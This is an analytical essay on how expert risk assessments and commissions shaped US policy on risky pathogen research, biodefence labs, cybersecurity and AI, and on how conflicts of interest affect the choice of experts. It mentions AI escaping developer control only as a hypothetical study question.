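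If an accident with a modified strain is twice as likely to start an outbreak as one with the unmodified strain, and the outbreak would do five times as much harm, the modified strain is ten times as risky. This comparison doesn't depend on the accident rate, which nobody knew well, as long as the rate is the same for both strains.

But an official cannot use a ratio alone to decide whether to allow an experiment, because a tenfold increase can leave the risk small or large, depending on the baseline. If work on the unmodified strain causes one death per million years of laboratory work, the modified strain causes ten, which many people would accept. If work on the unmodified strain causes one death per hundred years, the modified strain causes one every ten years.

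The ratio also depends on the strain chosen for comparison. At an Academies meeting in February 2016, Casagrande discussed using the 1918 pandemic influenza strain as a benchmark. Most modified strains would probably look fairly safe compared with that strain, one of the deadliest viruses in history, but much less safe compared with seasonal flu.

NIH commissioned a separate ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid, a bioethicist at Monash University in Australia. His task included developing a framework the board could use to weigh the risks and benefits and reach a decision. Separating this work from the technical assessment was sensible, because most of the people who might die in a pandemic are not the scientists who choose to run the experiment, and a calculation of expected deaths cannot determine how much risk one group may impose on another. The ethics paper also made it harder to present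 a value judgement as a technical finding.

Critics objected to the quality of the data and to how the government had organized the review. Casagrande acknowledged data gaps in his February talk. The thousand-page analysis could not make up for missing records of how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Its relative method worked around that problem but did not solve it.

The objection about independence mainly concerned NIH's role, because NIH funded much of the disputed research, chose and paid the contractor, and provided the advisory board's staff. NIH's position resembled that of the Atomic Energy Commission, but with better safeguards. Gryphon ran no virus laboratories, the board debated the results in public, and its January 2016 meeting included both critics of the research and the two scientists who had led the bird flu experiments. Still, Gryphon faced the usual pressure on a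 contractor to please its client, and another department could have held the contract instead of NIH.

In May 2016 the board recommended extra review for only a small subset of gain-of-function studies. Gryphon's comparisons probably helped, since a ratio is a reasonable way to separate experiments that add a lot of risk from those that add little. In January 2017 the White House issued guidance that drew on the board's advice. The health department adopted a review process based on that guidance in December, and NIH lifted the pause after more than three years. The pause had given officials and scientists a reason to finish the review, because the affected research could not get new federal money until they did.

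### The rules after the pandemic

The 2017 arrangements lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic made the subject political. In May 2024 the White House required special review for more studies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concerns about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. NSABB had also urged broader oversight in 2023. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of government policy on this research, gave the new rules an A minus in a New York Times interview (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He found them clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information.

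A year later President Trump ordered tighter restrictions on federally funded gain-of-function research and a replacement for the 2024 policy. NIH began suspending projects, but the government missed its deadlines for issuing the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

The replacement came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for life sciences research involving countries or institutions of concern. A single national body must review any experiment that might qualify as dangerous before an agency can fund it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years.

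The policy calls this an "independent third-party review body", but it is only partly independent of the government. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. The policy does improve transparency. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names and an annual report. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work falls outside the rules.

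Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, wrote that the policy's broad categories could impede the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM 2026). Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

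Gryphon's study informed a decision in 2016 and 2017, but its method did not become a lasting part of the rules. The 2026 policy sets no maximum probability or ratio. Its criteria are whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood" and whether the consequences could be significant, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about both.

An unsolicited warning seems to have had a faster effect. In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning against creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Nineteen months later, a footnote in the policy included their creation in the ban. The warning was easier to act on than Gryphon's study because nobody had yet made such an organism, so few scientists stood to lose from a ban.

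### Two estimates for a laboratory in Kansas

The Department of Homeland Security wanted to replace its ageing animal disease centre on Plum Island, New York, with a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, a region with many cattle. The Government Accountability Office questioned the department's analysis of how foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock disease, might spread if it escaped. Congress ordered a risk assessment of the site, told the National Research Council to review the assessment, and barred the department from committing construction money until the council finished.

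The department had estimated the risks of various escape routes but had not combined them over the laboratory's expected life. The review committee combined them in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) and concluded that the department's own figures implied a nearly 70 percent chance, over 50 years, of an escape that caused an infection outside. The committee thought the true risk could well be higher than 70 percent. Such an escape would cause $9 billion to $50 billion in damage. The department had called the risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere, but it had never calculated that other risk.

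Congress ordered a new assessment and a new review, and again withheld the construction money. In February 2012 the department added up 142 possible events and estimated the chance of an accidental release at about 0.11 percent over 50 years. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) confirms both figures.

To convert them to yearly rates, suppose the chance of a release is the same every year, *p*. The chance of at least one release in 50 years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 70 percent when *p* is about 2.4 percent.

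| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | Nearly 70% | About 0.11% |
| Chance per year | About 2.4%, or 1 in 42 | About 0.002%, or 1 in 46,000 |
| What it measures | A release that causes infection outside | Any accidental release |
| Most likely cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |

The yearly estimate had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. The real difference was larger, since some releases would cause no infections. An Associated Press story in KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012) reported that supporters of the laboratory credited improvements in its design, and that Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas said the new assessment confirmed the design was sound. The local station's headline gave the risk as .01 percent, a tenth of the figure in the story.

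The second review committee agreed that better plans might explain some of the fall, but it did not trust the new number. According to the assessment, natural disasters were about 20 times as likely to cause a release as the laboratory's own operations, which implies an operational release only about once in a million years. The committee considered such low risks inconsistent with most complex industrial systems.

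The committee found several reasons for the low figure. For at least one escape route, the department had assumed, with little justification, that workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar facilities. It had also treated all events as independent, a mistake also made in the reactor study. Many other inputs were too optimistic, and these errors compound when the inputs are multiplied together. If five numbers are each ten times too low, the result is 100,000 times too low. In many cases the committee could not reproduce the department's results.

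Other errors overstated the risk. The department had used a measure of earthquake shaking suited to taller buildings, and had assumed that any sufficiently strong tornado would release all the available virus. The committee therefore thought the department had overstated the risk from natural disasters and understated the risk from daily work. It gave no corrected total, and warned that a poor risk assessment did not mean the building was unsafe.

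The planned laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, is probably the clearest case of direct influence among the biological assessments, because Congress had made its funding depend on a review. The 2010 committee complained that the plans left out backup air filters to save money, and by 2012 the designs appeared to meet international standards. But Congress required only that the Academies complete the review, not that the department's risk assessment pass it. The 2012 committee called the assessment an insufficient basis for judging the risk, but supported the country's need for this kind of research. Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012) reported that Kansas's senators and governor responded with a joint statement the same day. The department built the laboratory, and officials dedicated it in 2023.

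### A forecast with a date

In 2007 Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended. Its nine members, led by the former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, spent six months on the study and interviewed more than 250 experts. *World at Risk* (2008), the commission's report, predicted that unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would "more likely than not" use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

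The forecast attracted more attention and criticism than the recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. In January 2010 the commission followed up with a report card on the government's progress. One of the failing grades was for the country's ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and prevent mass casualties. Grades are an easy way to keep a report in the news, and they give officials a reason to respond to it.

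By the end of 2013, terrorists had not carried out the kind of attack most readers of the forecast would have imagined, though its wording left some room for argument. In April of that year, somebody mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, and American law counts toxins as biological weapons. But the letters killed nobody, so they are weak grounds for calling the forecast correct.

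A single miss is weak evidence against the forecasters. A sceptic who put the chance of an attack at 5 percent would have given a 95 percent chance to there being no attack, while a forecaster who said 51 percent would have given it 49 percent. The absence of an attack therefore favours the sceptic by only about two to one. If the commission had meant 90 percent, the ratio would be more than nine to one. Nobody can say how wrong the commission was, because its phrase "more likely than not" covers both 51 and 90 percent.

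The commission's forecast is even harder to judge because it applied only if governments failed to act. Its defenders can argue that governments did act and so prevented an attack. The commission's own failing grades are evidence against that argument, although they concerned the response to an attack more than its prevention.

The forecast probably did more damage to the commission's public credibility than to its statistical record. Few people read a commission's reasoning, so once the predicted date passes without an attack, sceptics can easily dismiss the whole report, including advice on disease surveillance and laboratory security that would have been sensible even if an attack was unlikely. RAND later avoided this risk by declining to give Congress a total probability, but that left readers with nothing to check. A numerical forecast that defined what counted as an attack would have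 been a fairer test of the commission's judgement.

### Biotechnology and AI in 2025

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, published its main report in April 2025. It called for at least $15 billion of federal spending over five years, mainly to keep the United States ahead of China. Biosecurity was only one part of that agenda. The commission has continued this broader work, releasing a paper in October 2026 on using biotechnology to secure the country's fertilizer supply (Bergeson 2026, *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America’s Fertilizer Supply*). Legislators who care about industry and defence are a natural audience for its reports, and most studies of catastrophe lack such an audience. But safety advice can easily be overlooked among proposals for growth.

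The commission's influence is difficult to separate from other pressures. For example, the United States has moved towards requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry support for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents. A commission can add to such momentum, but it would be hard to show that the commission created it.

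The National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* dealt more directly with an emerging danger. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI had told the Defense Department to commission it, but President Trump revoked the order before the Academies published the report in March 2025. The committee found that AI tools could already help to design simpler biological molecules but could not design an entirely new virus. It recommended monitoring the technology, in particular the data available to train it.

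Part of that finding soon needed updating. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that some of the genomes worked. They had started from a well-known natural virus, so the result did not flatly contradict the committee. But it came six months after the report, which supports the committee's case for continued monitoring.

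The Academies still promote the study, and *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists it among their main contributions on the subject. Policy has since moved in a similar direction, though the study's role is unclear. The ban in the July 2026 policy does not cover purely computational biology unless foreign entities of concern are involved. The policy also directs the White House science office to convene a group to monitor advances where AI and biology meet.

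## What did commissions on cybersecurity change?

Scientists wrote most of the biological assessments and then had to wait for officials or legislators to act. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018, included sitting legislators and drafted its own bills. Congress enacted many more of its proposals than it had from two earlier groups that also warned about the country's dependence on computers.

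### Two early warnings

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the first of these studies, the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The committee wrote that "we are at risk" because computers now controlled power supplies, communications, aviation and financial services. Its first recommendation was a common set of security principles, somewhat like a building code, that buyers could ask for and sellers could meet. The committee also recommended more research, better education and clearer rules on exporting security products.

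The most ambitious proposal was an Information Security Foundation, a non-profit body that would set criteria for judging commercial systems and carry out research. The committee did not think trade associations could do this work, since sellers had shown no leadership on security. It wanted computer users to have a strong role in running the foundation.

Nobody set up the foundation, although the federal government's National Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board included it among the topics in its 1991 annual report. The foundation had no obvious founder, and it needed support from sellers who had neglected security and buyers who had not demanded it. A professional association later organized a committee to write the principles, but companies were free to ignore them. The government relaxed its controls on exporting encryption in 2000, but only after years of lobbying and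 lawsuits, so the study probably deserves little of the credit.

In July 1996 President Clinton ordered a commission to study physical and electronic threats to the systems the country depends on. Robert Marsh, a retired Air Force general, chaired it. The order provided for ten members from the federal government and ten from outside, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1997). Employees of AT&T and IBM served alongside officials. The commission was to identify the critical systems, assess their weaknesses and propose a national policy, including any new laws or regulations.

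The commission reported in October 1997. It found no evidence of an impending cyberattack that could cripple the country, according to the Federalist Society's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, and based its case on growing vulnerability instead. A year without such an attack could not disprove this argument, which made it safer than the forecast with a specific date that the commission on weapons of mass destruction made 11 years later.

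Marsh's group recommended a lead agency for each sector of the economy, a council of company and government leaders, and a way for companies to share information about attacks. It also recommended spending $500 million on security research the following year. According to Computerworld's *US government calls for cyberterrorism plan in wake of study*, Marsh released that figure separately while the full report stayed classified.

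Federal agencies could comment before the president responded. In May 1998 Clinton issued a directive that adopted much of the proposed structure, but carrying it out took years. He announced nominees for the council only shortly before leaving office in January 2001. At about the same time, companies including Cisco, IBM and Microsoft announced an information-sharing centre for their industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* (2001). That June the Congressional Research Service (2001) described Congress's support for the programme as mixed and questioned whether companies would be able and willing to share information with the government.

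The lead agencies lasted longest. Congress wrote them into law, under a new name, in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, more than 23 years after Marsh's commission reported. By then the Solarium Commission had also recommended doing so.

### Legislators who drafted their own bills

Congress created the Solarium Commission in the annual defence act that became law in August 2018. It was named after a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had three teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union. Four of its 14 members were sitting legislators, including the two chairs, Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin. Another four were senior officials, including the director of the FBI, and six came from outside the government, including the head of a large electricity company. The same act created the National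 Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had no sitting legislators.

The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. They supported a strategy it called layered cyber deterrence, which meant encouraging other countries to behave responsibly, making attacks less rewarding, and imposing costs on attackers.

The commission's staff then turned many of the recommendations into bill text. A recommendation such as "strengthen the agency" still requires somebody to decide which law to amend, what powers to grant and which congressional committee must agree, and a proposal can stall at any of these points. The commission published more than 50 legislative proposals, which a sympathetic member of Congress could introduce almost unchanged.

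Most of the successful proposals passed as part of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for six decades, so a measure attached to it does not need separate time on the legislative calendar. King, Gallagher and a third commissioner, Representative Jim Langevin, sat on the armed services committees that write the bill. The act for fiscal year 2021 contained about 25 of the commission's recommendations. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

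The best-known result was the National Cyber Director, a Senate-confirmed White House official who coordinates cyber policy across the government. The first Trump administration had abolished a similar but weaker post in 2018. Chris Inglis, one of the six outside commissioners, became the first director in 2021, and the Senate confirmed the third, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025.

This is direct influence, which can be checked by comparing the text of the law with the commission's proposal. The office's effect on security is harder to establish. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, credit the office with bringing agencies together and shaping strategy. They also complain that it can review agencies' cyber budgets but not align them, and that it has no mandate to reconcile conflicting regulations.

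The commission's legislator members could vote for its proposals in Congress and had a personal reason to keep pushing them after it had reported. This did not help much when a proposal would have taken power from other legislators. The commission wanted each chamber to create a single committee on cybersecurity, but Ma and Montgomery write that Congress has shown "no appetite" for this. The commission also recommended re-establishing the Office of Technology Assessment, without success.

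A commission also loses votes in Congress when its members leave office. Of the four legislators, Langevin and Senator Ben Sasse left in January 2023, and Gallagher resigned in April 2024. Only King remained when the new administration began cutting cyber programmes in 2025. The other three might not have stopped the cuts had they stayed, but a commission that relies on its own members for influence should expect to lose some of it within a few elections.

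A commission of this kind also gives up some technical depth. Most of the 14 commissioners were politicians, officials, executives or policy specialists, and they depended on staff and outside experts for technical detail. That suited a study mainly about how to organize the government against a danger that nearly everyone accepted, but it would work less well for a disputed technical question, such as whether an AI system could escape its developer's control. Legislators can't easily settle such a question by negotiation, and they may be tempted to favour the answer that could pass. The Solarium members did make some proposals with poor prospects, but outsiders cannot tell what they left out.

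### How the commission keeps score

The defence act for fiscal year 2021 also required the commission to review each year what had happened to its recommendations. This was an improvement, because Marsh's commission had disbanded after it reported. The annual reviews give the following percentages for the original 82 recommendations.

| Status | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
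| Implemented | 22.0 | 30.5 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
| Nearing implementation | 13.4 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| On track | 43.9 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Progress limited | 15.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Significant barriers | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The number of implemented recommendations rose from 18 in 2021 to 39 in 2024, then fell to 29 in 2025, the first substantial reversal. A recommendation could lose its implemented status without Congress repealing a law. For example, the State Department's bureau for cyber diplomacy still existed but had lost money and staff and had no confirmed leader, so Ma and Montgomery moved that recommendation from full to partial implementation. The Biden administration had re-established an intelligence centre for cyber threats, in line with another recommendation, but in August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced that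 the centre would close.

The project does not appear to have published a 2026 count by early December, although it published the 2025 count in October 2025. The project continues, and Montgomery was still its executive director in November, according to the author's note to *Government tech debt is a national security risk* (2026).

The scoring rules are fairly generous. A recommendation counts as implemented once Congress passes it into law, the president issues an order or somebody takes "other definitive action", whether or not the measure works. For example, the commission wanted a regular national cycle for assessing risks to infrastructure. Ma and Montgomery count this as fully implemented because a presidential memorandum of April 2024 directed the Department of Homeland Security to create one. Each recommendation also has the same weight, so a national exercise held every two years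 counts as much as the National Cyber Director.

There is no category for recommendations that Congress has considered and rejected. The lowest category, "significant barriers", covers recommendations that are unlikely to progress soon but are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". A commission could keep a rejected proposal in this category indefinitely.

The people who do the scoring have an interest in a high count, because it suggests that the commission mattered and that its successor deserves support. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a non-profit project, funded mostly by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, according to CPO Magazine. Montgomery was executive director of both. Scholars who compare commissions statistically usually do their own scoring, which avoids this problem.

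The 2025 review overstated the commission's progress in at least one sentence. The commission later added 34 recommendations in white papers, making 116 in all, and Ma and Montgomery write that "more than three-quarters" of these are implemented or nearing implementation. Their chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, which is 68 percent. The discrepancy may simply be a mistake, perhaps a phrase carried over from a year when the share was higher, but an outside reviewer would have had less reason to miss it.

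On the other hand, the review did report a large fall, and it briefly explains most of its ratings, so a sceptical reader can check them. But bad news can also help an advocacy project, and the review asks for more money and staff for several of the bodies whose decline it records. The counts are most useful as a list of what became law and what later weakened. They are much less useful as a measure of how safe the country is or how much the commission caused, since some of the measures would probably have passed without it.

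### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden took a different approach in 2021 by ordering the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was loosely modeled on the body that investigates air crashes. It examined particular incidents, so its work was closer to an accident inquiry than to an assessment of future danger. It had no legislators, only federal officials and private experts, many of them from technology companies, and its deputy chair was a Google executive.

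This gave the board technical knowledge that the Solarium commissioners mostly lacked, but also created conflicts of interest. Members often had to sit out reviews because of their ties to the companies involved. The board could bring in specialists for a single case, but could not easily give them a vote. Greene, who led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later joined the board, describes these problems in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) and suggests solving them with temporary voting members.

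The board completed three reviews. The most important concerned a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and stole tens of thousands of messages from American government accounts. In its March 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticized the company's security culture. The board's repeated questioning also led Microsoft to correct a public statement about how the hackers had probably obtained a crucial digital key.

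Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to "Do Security" when security conflicted with another priority. Greene credits the board with this, and the timing supports that, though Greene had advised the board's chair during the review. But Microsoft had already announced a security programme in November 2023, before the report came out. The board probably made the company go further and faster than it would have alone.

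The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. Microsoft cooperated, perhaps because refusing would have looked worse to its government customers, but a company with less to lose might not. Greene recommends a limited power to demand information, with approval from officials outside the board, and expects that companies would then cooperate without the board having to use it.

Companies also mistook the board for part of CISA, the federal cyber defence agency (a separate body from the AI testing centre, CAISI), a problem that a subpoena would not have solved. The board sent its recommendations to the Homeland Security secretary through CISA's director. In late 2024 it began a review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, while companies were still trying to remove the hackers. Some victims feared that whatever they told CISA to get help would reach the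 board. Greene calls the failure to make the board visibly independent perhaps the designers' biggest mistake, and argues that the board should wait until an incident is over before reviewing it.

The board never finished that work. In January 2025 the acting Homeland Security secretary dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The decision also removed the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Trump left Biden's order creating the review board in force, but by September 2025 the administration had appointed no new members. Senators including Mark Warner of Virginia urged the department to re-establish the review board.

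The board appears to have no successor yet, though legislators have proposed some. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill for a federal board to investigate cyberattacks carried out with AI and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Two months later, after a series of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither bill had become law by early December.

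## How are experts chosen when those who know most have a stake?

Conflicts of interest like those on the Cyber Safety Review Board usually involve money, but experts can have other stakes in a study's result, and the rules deal with those less well.

In a study of whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, a panel member who owns shares in a developer may steer the panel towards asking how to deploy agents safely instead of whether to deploy them at all. An employee with no shares may still feel loyal to the company, and so accept its internal tests as evidence but dismiss an outsider's account of a near miss. A professor who has spent ten years warning about AI, or ridiculing such warnings, has a public position to protect and may demand proof only from the other side. A testing firm may depend on the developer for access to its next model, or on an agency for its next contract,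 which gives it a reason to call failures "areas for improvement". Any of these stakes can affect the question, the evidence or the wording, and the experts may not notice.

### The rules and their gaps

US procurement rules mostly concern what else a contractor sells. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* requires officials to avoid, neutralize or mitigate significant conflicts before awarding a contract. They usually do this by restricting the contractor's later work. For example, a firm that defines how an agency's rocket fuel must perform may not then win the contract to develop or produce it. In another of the regulation's examples, which is closer to AI, a firm that helps a regulator process licence applications should not advise the applicants at the same time or for a reasonable period afterwards. But an agency head can waive any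 of these rules in writing, and the regulation has no standard clause that makes bidders disclose their conflicts.

In 2022 Congress ordered an update to the conflict-of-interest rules for federal contractors, after reports that the consultancy McKinsey had advised the Food and Drug Administration while also working for opioid makers. The draft rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025), would require bidders to disclose conflicts, and it defines "impaired objectivity" as a problem in its own right. Officials could still accept that risk if they judged it manageable and outweighed by the benefit of hiring the firm. The final rule was due in June 2024. In July 2026 four senators from both parties wrote to ask why it still wasn't finished (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026).

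The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires balanced viewpoints and advice free of inappropriate influence. For committees that the executive branch creates, these requirements apply only "to the extent they are applicable", and the National Academies point out that the act does not define that extent. In the 1970s a senator sued over the National Petroleum Council, alleging that all its members represented the oil industry, but the courts dismissed the case because the senator lacked standing. In *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the decisions about balance a "legal quagmire". Judges have since enforced the requirement in some cases, including one about the Energy Department's climate group. But nobody has settled which viewpoints need balancing, so five AI developers who disagree with one another might count as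 either balanced or completely one-sided.

Ethics law treats most part-time advisers as "special government employees", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. They commit a crime if they work on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances or their employer's, although an agency can waive the rule for a committee member it needs. Broad policy advice, such as how much the government should spend on AI, usually doesn't count as a particular matter. Most of these advisers file their financial disclosures confidentially. Some agencies avoided this review by appointing experts as "representatives", a category meant for people who speak for a group such as farmers or manufacturers. GAO objected to the practice in 2004, and the government's ethics office agreed that it was inappropriate.

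The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from bias. *NAS on COI* (Pielke, 2010) quotes an older version of their policy, which defined a conflict as "something more than individual bias", ordinarily a financial interest that the committee's work could directly affect. The Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) disqualifies candidates who have a conflict but allows those with strong views if they remain open to changing them. The Academies may then need to add members with contrasting views. Members must also disclose relevant ties and publications from the previous five years.

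The Academies can make an exception if they cannot find anyone available with the necessary expertise and no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict when they form the committee and again in the report. The statute is looser than the policy, requiring only "best efforts" to avoid undisclosed conflicts (quoted in ORI's *Introduction to RCR*). POGO (2021), a watchdog group, wants the Academies to justify each exception publicly. It also objects that the policy ignores any asset worth less than $15,000, so a member of a drug panel could own just under that amount of a drug company's stock.

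Whether an expert has a conflict of interest can depend on the definition. BioEdge's *National Academies respond to conflict of interest claims* reports that a review in the journal *PLOS One* found that six of the 20 members of an Academies panel on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the panel's report did not disclose. Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report ‘tainted’* (2016) excerpts a reply from the panel's side, which said that the Academies had checked all 20 members against their own criteria and found no conflicts. Both statements could be true if the critics used a wider definition. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* reports that the Academies began revising their policy in 2017, after several such revelations.

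The other dispute concerns a panel on the future need for research on monkeys and other primates. The Academies flagged two members who worked with companies that make alternatives to animal testing, but none of those who made a living from primate research. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* objects to this. The institute is an advocacy group, but its objection has merit, because scientists whose careers depend on primate research have at least as much to lose as those who work with companies that make alternatives.

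| Stake | Procurement rules | FACA | Ethics law for part-time advisers | National Academies policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Restrict work that could favour the contractor's own products | No direct rule | Bars work on particular matters, unless waived | Disqualifies, unless unavoidable |
| Institutional loyalty | Cover the firm's business interests only | Balance of viewpoints | Treats an employer's finances like the adviser's own, with exemptions | Disqualifies current employees of affected companies; requires disclosure of past ties |
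| Settled public position | No direct rule | Balance of viewpoints | No direct rule | Requires an open mind, disclosure and sometimes opposing members |
| Dependence for access or future work | Can bar follow-on contracts | Forbids inappropriate influence, without defining it | Covers talks about a future job | Covers paid work and restricted research funding, but does not mention access |

### Team B

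In 1976 the organizers of a rival assessment of the Soviet nuclear threat chose experts because of their settled views. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, had proposed the assessment because it thought the annual intelligence estimates understated the threat. The board had some grounds for thinking so. The 1964 estimate forecast 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371, as Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, recounts in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it.

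Three outside teams received the same secret data as the government's analysts. One studied air defences, one studied missile accuracy, and the third, usually called Team B, studied Soviet objectives under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organizers "deliberately selected" members known to take "a more somber view" of the threat. The team had twelve weeks to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates indicated. Capable people can make a good case for many conclusions, so the terms of reference favoured one answer as much as the membership did.

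Pipes's team concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused government analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The charge was partly fair, and Garthoff gives his own examples. But the team sometimes treated evidence much worse than the analysts did. It knew that the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without using sound, and it couldn't understand why no working system had been found. It suggested that the Soviets might therefore have already deployed one. By that reasoning, no observation could have reassured the team. Someone assessing AI could make the same mistake by treating every safe test result as a sign that the model is hiding something.

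Later evidence contradicted the team. It forecast perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235, according to *How We Got Oversold on Overkill* (Cahn, 1993). Cahn had been an arms-control official under President Carter. Soviet archives also settled much of the argument about missile accuracy, measured by the radius within which half the warheads land. Before 1976 the official estimate for the newest Soviet missiles was about 470 metres. After the outsiders challenged it, analysts generally assumed about 400. Data in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) show that the true figure was 650 to 700 metres. The official estimate had already overstated Soviet accuracy, and the outsiders' challenge increased the error. Podvig calculates that Soviet missiles in 1991 were barely as capable of destroying American silos as US intelligence had judged them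 to be ten years earlier.

Soviet intentions are harder to establish, but the archives suggest that planners concentrated on being able to retaliate. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes interviews in which nearly all the former officials said they had thought the United States was preparing to strike first.

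The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that outside review was legitimate but that the membership of Pipes's team had "predetermined" the outcome. It also faulted the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. It judged the two technical teams much more favorably because their discussions involved real give and take. However, the constructive discussion of missile accuracy, one of the technical subjects, still led to a worse estimate.

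Garthoff thinks the exercise had little direct effect on the estimates. It probably affected public opinion more, because somebody leaked its conclusions and Pipes and two other members took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against what it saw as a Soviet drive for dominance. The team still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), for example, argues that the analytical faults the team identified persist.

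Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, gave the best defence of choosing experts this way. Pipes argued that a factual claim is true or false whatever its author's motives, and that nobody accuses a doctor who diagnoses a fatal illness of wishing the patient ill. Pipes also complained that scientists who favoured arms control had themselves kept opponents such as the physicist Edward Teller off an influential White House committee. The argument about motives is sound when readers can check the claim, but hardly anyone could check Team B's, because the evidence was secret and the best of it was in Moscow. Readers had to judge the claim by how the organizers had chosen its authors.

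### The National Security Commission on AI

The dispute over the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was about its members' financial interests. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who still held a large stake in its parent company, chaired the 15-member commission. Other members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior figures from Microsoft and Google. In March 2021 the commission urged the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and warned that China could overtake the United States in AI.

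In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt and funds he helped finance had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he led the commission. He had disclosed investments to the government, but in a filing that the public could not see. CNBC found no sign that he had broken the law, and a spokesperson said he had followed all the rules. That December Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon how it had handled Schmidt's possible conflicts of interest.

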